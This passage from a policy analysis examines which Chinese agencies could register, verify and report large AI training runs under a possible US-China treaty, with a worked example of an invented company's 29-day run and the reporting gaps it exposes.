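Even so, an ethics committee is a poor substitute for an inspector because the developer appoints and funds it, although the measures require the developer to protect its independence. The outside experts give a second opinion, but provincial authorities organize their review for most private companies, and authorities that have spent heavily to attract an AI company may be reluctant to find fault with it.

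Enforcement is also indirect because the measures set no fines of their own. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), referred to the law on scientific progress and other unnamed laws for penalties. The final text also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It is not obvious that any of these laws would punish a company merely for leaving a training run out of a register.

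Article 29 makes MOST responsible for guiding the supervision of science ethics nationwide and gives MIIT the lead on AI. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot program in provincial-level regions that have national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The results may show whether provincial offices have enough qualified people.

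### Power supplies, research projects and imported chips

The NDRC can learn about a large data center before it is built, because its rules require developers of energy-intensive projects to submit their expected consumption for review, usually to provincial officials. Since 2022 the NDRC has also steered data centers toward eight regional hubs, many of them in the west, where electricity is cheaper. The National Data Administration, which the NDRC supervises, now does much of this planning.

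The NDRC would be good at finding undeclared sites, because a large cluster needs a grid connection and a lot of power. But it could not tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Its officials also may not want to police investment that the agency approves and promotes.

MOST is most familiar with state-funded research. It would see a university's grant proposal for a large model, but it has less contact with private companies that pay for their own chips. Its role in industry also shrank in 2023, when a government restructuring moved its work on high-tech industrial policy to MIIT. This may help explain why MIIT leads on AI ethics even though MOST oversees science ethics in general.

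Customs can count imported chips from the importers' declarations, if the declarations are honest, but chips made and used in China never pass through customs. Imports are becoming a smaller share of China's chips. In November 2026, Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a license, while China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne.

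Chinese developers use some chips that are outside China. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. A run on rented machines in Malaysia would not appear in Chinese customs data or power records. A treaty would have to specify whether China must report runs on its territory, runs by its companies, or both. Requiring reports on runs by its companies would make the developer's own report much more important.

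### Who spoke for China on AI

#### Geneva, May 2024

The MFA led the Chinese delegation at the first official AI talks with the United States, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired them. Officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also took part, according to the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated. Neither MOFCOM nor the MFA's arms control department appears in the readout.

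Geopolitechs argues that China treated the meeting partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. That would explain why the America desk was in charge. The technical agencies attended in a supporting role, and the two sides produced no joint statement or project.

#### New York and Washington, September 2026

More than two years passed before the next official dialogue. The MFA announced in May 2026 that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in July Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks.

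China's trade team ended up leading China's side of the AI talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng headed the delegation that met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20, and the two sides discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk reported that Li Chenggang, China's international trade negotiator and a senior MOFCOM official, told reporters about the AI talks.

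Four days later a MOFCOM spokesperson said the dialogue had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that MOFCOM would stay in contact with Washington on follow-up work under that mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Greer had kept American export controls on AI chips off the agenda, according to 凤凰网's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026), so the trade setting did not mean the two sides were bargaining over chips.

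During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the November round to cover methods for testing models.

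By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). These details matter in an emergency. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

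#### What the delegations say about domestic administration

The choice of negotiator is weak evidence about who would administer a treaty within China. The lead in the talks passed from the MFA to the trade team between 2024 and 2026, but the CAC kept its role in filings and MIIT gained new duties on AI ethics. The change may have had more to do with Washington, where the White House and the State Department led in 2024 and Trump later gave the job to Bessent, who was already negotiating with He Lifeng on trade.

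China brought four supporting agencies to Geneva, the civilian bodies with the most authority over AI research, services and infrastructure. This suggests it would consult all four before accepting a duty on computing power, but doesn't show which would be in charge.

If Vice Premier He continued to oversee the AI dialogue, he would also be an obvious person to coordinate the ministries at home. He would still need one of them to keep the register and send out inspectors.

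### Four possible arrangements

Most recent proposals by Chinese scholars cover what Beijing and Washington should discuss but not which Chinese office should do the work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University opposes seeking a single grand bargain on AI and would instead divide the subject into separate tracks and insist on reciprocity, 凤凰网 reports. He also wants the incident channel to have designated contacts, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures. A colleague at his Tsinghua center recommends exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on possible AI accidents and shared terminology, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

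If China negotiated separate agreements on exports and incidents, MOFCOM might administer the export agreement and the CAC the one on incidents. The four arrangements below mainly concern a broader treaty that covers training runs and data centers.

#### MOFCOM leads through export licensing

MOFCOM has the strongest enforcement powers over technology that leaves China. If its proposed AI controls become final, its officials will have to judge whether a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, which a treaty might also require. MOFCOM already runs a registration platform, investigates companies and belongs to the trade mechanism that hosts the AI dialogue.

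The arrangement would work well for a treaty about transfers. In May 2026 Bessent said he wanted the talks to help keep powerful models away from groups outside government control. China could carry out a duty to do this largely by licensing exports and checking buyers, though openly released models would be a problem.

MOFCOM's export licensing would work badly for a treaty about training AI models, because it doesn't cover a model that a company trains in Hangzhou and keeps there. MOFCOM would need a new legal power over domestic research and engineers who can read training records. Foreign governments might also distrust its declarations, because they know MOFCOM as the ministry that restricts rare earths during trade disputes.

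#### MIIT hosts a national authority

China could administer duties on computing power and AI models the way it administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. The office that implements the convention is now in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Companies declare what they make, officials check the declarations, and the office receives international inspectors.

MIIT already has much of what it would need to administer duties on computing power and AI models. It knows the telecom, chip and data center industries, and it can revise the ethics list with MOST. It also oversees the agencies for the defense industry and atomic energy. The atomic energy agency's contact with international nuclear inspectors could be useful when China decides how much foreigners may see.

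One objection to MIIT administering these duties is that it also promotes the AI industry. Officials who want a Chinese company to catch up with American rivals may be slow to report that it has broken a limit. The ministry faced a similar conflict over chemicals, but most chemical companies matter less to China's hopes for national power.

The chemical precedent is also imperfect. Moving a chemical plant takes years, but a developer can move a training run to rented machines in a few days. Inspectors can test a chemical sample for a banned substance, but they can't tell by looking at a rack of AI chips whether it is training a model or running one for users. MIIT would therefore have to rely more on logs, and might need the kind of special hardware Shavit proposed.

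MIIT cannot give orders to the NDRC, MOFCOM or the CAC, so a vice premier would probably need to oversee the work, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

#### The CAC extends its filings

The CAC could add a few lines to its existing forms. A company filing a chatbot would state how much computation the underlying model used, which chips it ran on and where. This arrangement would be the fastest to start, because hundreds of companies already know the procedure and local offices already process the forms.

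The CAC would also get the information too late, because a company files before it offers a service to the public, when the training run is already over. To cover earlier stages, the CAC would have to regulate research that never reaches the public, which the 2023 measures deliberately exclude.

Foreign governments might also object to an inspectorate whose main job is controlling speech. They could accept its count of training runs more easily than its safety tests, since a model scores well on those tests partly by avoiding forbidden political subjects. The CAC would be a more natural choice to run the incident channel, because it already collects companies' reports of serious cybersecurity incidents. An AI system's attack on a network would probably lead to such a report.

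#### A new office coordinates the rest

In 2023, scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law that proposed a national office to oversee AI development. Companies would have needed permits for listed high-risk uses. The model law was an academic draft, not a government bill, and the proposed office was intended for domestic regulation.

A treaty would add another reason to have a single office, because the work would involve at least six civilian bodies. The office could compare the NDRC's power data with MIIT's data center records and customs' import figures, and find a computing cluster that appeared in only one of them. It could also give foreign governments a single contact.

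But a new office would start with no inspectors, laboratories or data of its own. If it were only a committee that met a few times a year, each ministry could decide what to share with it. The export control coordination mechanism may have had similar trouble, since the authorities were planning a separate enforcement center a few months into its campaign against mineral smuggling.

China seems most likely to administer a treaty on training runs through an authority inside MIIT, with a vice premier or a small coordinating group above it. MIIT has the closest precedent and the most relevant technical staff, and the senior leader would make the other agencies cooperate. MOFCOM would probably keep control of transfers, since no other body could easily replace its licensing system. This forecast would be wrong if the treaty covered only exports or only incidents.

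### A training run of 29 days

Suppose a treaty requires China to give notice of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Cedar Models, an invented private company in Hangzhou, trains a model in Inner Mongolia on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, but training reaches only 40 percent of that speed because of delays in moving data.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

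10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If Cedar starts at midnight on March 1, 2027, it will reach the limit late on March 29. It would take 23 days at 50 percent utilization and 39 days at 30 percent. An official who knew only the number of chips could therefore be wrong about the date by more than a week.

#### Who could learn of the run

| Time | Event | Who could learn of it under current rules |
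|---|---|---|
| Before construction | The site's builder submits its expected energy use | Provincial planning officials or the NDRC |
| Before training | The chips arrive | Customs if the chips are imports; otherwise the chipmaker and the buyer |
| February 28 | Cedar's ethics committee approves the project | Cedar, and provincial officials if the project needs outside review |
| March 1 | Training starts and power use rises | Cedar, the site's operator and the power company |
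| March 29 | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Cedar, and perhaps the site's operator |
| Months later | Cedar prepares to offer the model to the public | The CAC |
| If Cedar sells the technology abroad | Cedar registers the export or applies for a license | MOFCOM |

Only Cedar is certain to know on the day it happens that the run has passed the limit. The site's operator can see that the chips are busy but may not know whether they are working on one model or several.

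Even registration under the ethics rules could come too late. China's 2023 general rules on science ethics give an organization 30 days after approval to register a listed project, so Cedar could register on March 30, a day after passing the limit, and still meet the deadline. The treaty would work much better if it required developers to give notice before a run started, based on their plans. Cedar could do this in February, when it already knows how many chips it has booked and how much data it intends to use.

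#### Who could check the report

Suppose Cedar reports a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit. An MIIT inspector could start with the size of the cluster. At full speed, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, enough for a larger run than Cedar reported. That doesn't prove Cedar lied, because no training run uses the chips' full speed and Cedar might have used some of the chips to serve customers.

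Power data would narrow the range a little. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would draw 140 megawatts and use about 97 million kilowatt-hours over the 29 days. An electricity bill showing much lower use would support Cedar's figure, but one showing about that much would show only that the machines were busy.

The inspector would then need the training logs, which record how much data the model processed and how its performance changed. Saved copies of the model from different dates would make the logs harder to fake. MIIT has no clear right to demand these logs and copies from a private company for this purpose, so China would probably need a new regulation, or at least an addition to the ethics measures.

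Cedar could also divide the run between two sites with 50,000 chips each. After 29 days, each site would have performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither would have reached the limit alone. Officials would have to add up the computation used for each model across both sites. The NDRC and the power companies could find the sites, but officials could learn only from Cedar's records that both were training the same model.

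#### Who would report it

If MIIT hosted the national authority, it would probably check Cedar's notice and give it to the MFA to send to the other governments. The MFA has reported to the United Nations on export controls in much the same way. MOFCOM might send the notice instead if the treaty grew out of the current trade talks.

The report might contain only the developer's name, the date and the approximate amount of computation, since companies would resist anything that revealed their methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, suggests that the two governments begin by exchanging technical information that leaves out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Such a report would fit his suggestion, but a suspicious government would find it hard to verify.

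### If the site is military

If the same 100,000 chips belonged to the armed forces, the run would still take 29 days, but most of the civilian arrangements would stop working. Inspectors from MIIT or the CAC could not enter the site without the military's permission, and a vice premier could not order a general to let them in.

Some civilians might still know that the site existed, because a power company would have connected it to the grid and a Chinese chipmaker would have delivered the processors. Secrecy rules would probably keep them from telling a civilian treaty office. Customs would see little if the chips came from a Chinese factory.

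The CMC would therefore have to choose one of its own departments to collect the information. The Equipment Development Department is one candidate because it works with civilian agencies on military exports, but running a computing center is different from buying or selling weapons. The CMC could also give the task to the department that operates the site, although that department would then be checking itself.

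The Central Military Commission might tell the Ministry of Foreign Affairs only that the military had carried out one run above the limit, without giving its location or purpose. Or the treaty might exempt military sites altogether, as governments often prefer. An exemption would leave a large gap, since Cedar could move a run to a military cluster and keep it off the civilian register.

China's record with chemical inspections is only a limited guide to how it would handle inspections of AI models. The 193 inspections outside civilian industry show that China can open some sensitive places to foreigners, but many of them probably concerned chemical weapons that Japan left behind after the Second World War. China has every reason to show inspectors those weapons, but no such reason to show them its army's newest AI models.

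Sites with both civilian and military users would be the hardest to handle. If a commercial data center rented 30,000 of its chips to a military research institute, MIIT could inspect the building but perhaps not the institute's records. The State Council and the CMC would need to agree beforehand on who reports the institute's computing runs. They could use their joint mechanism for major defense issues, or Xi could impose a rule on both.
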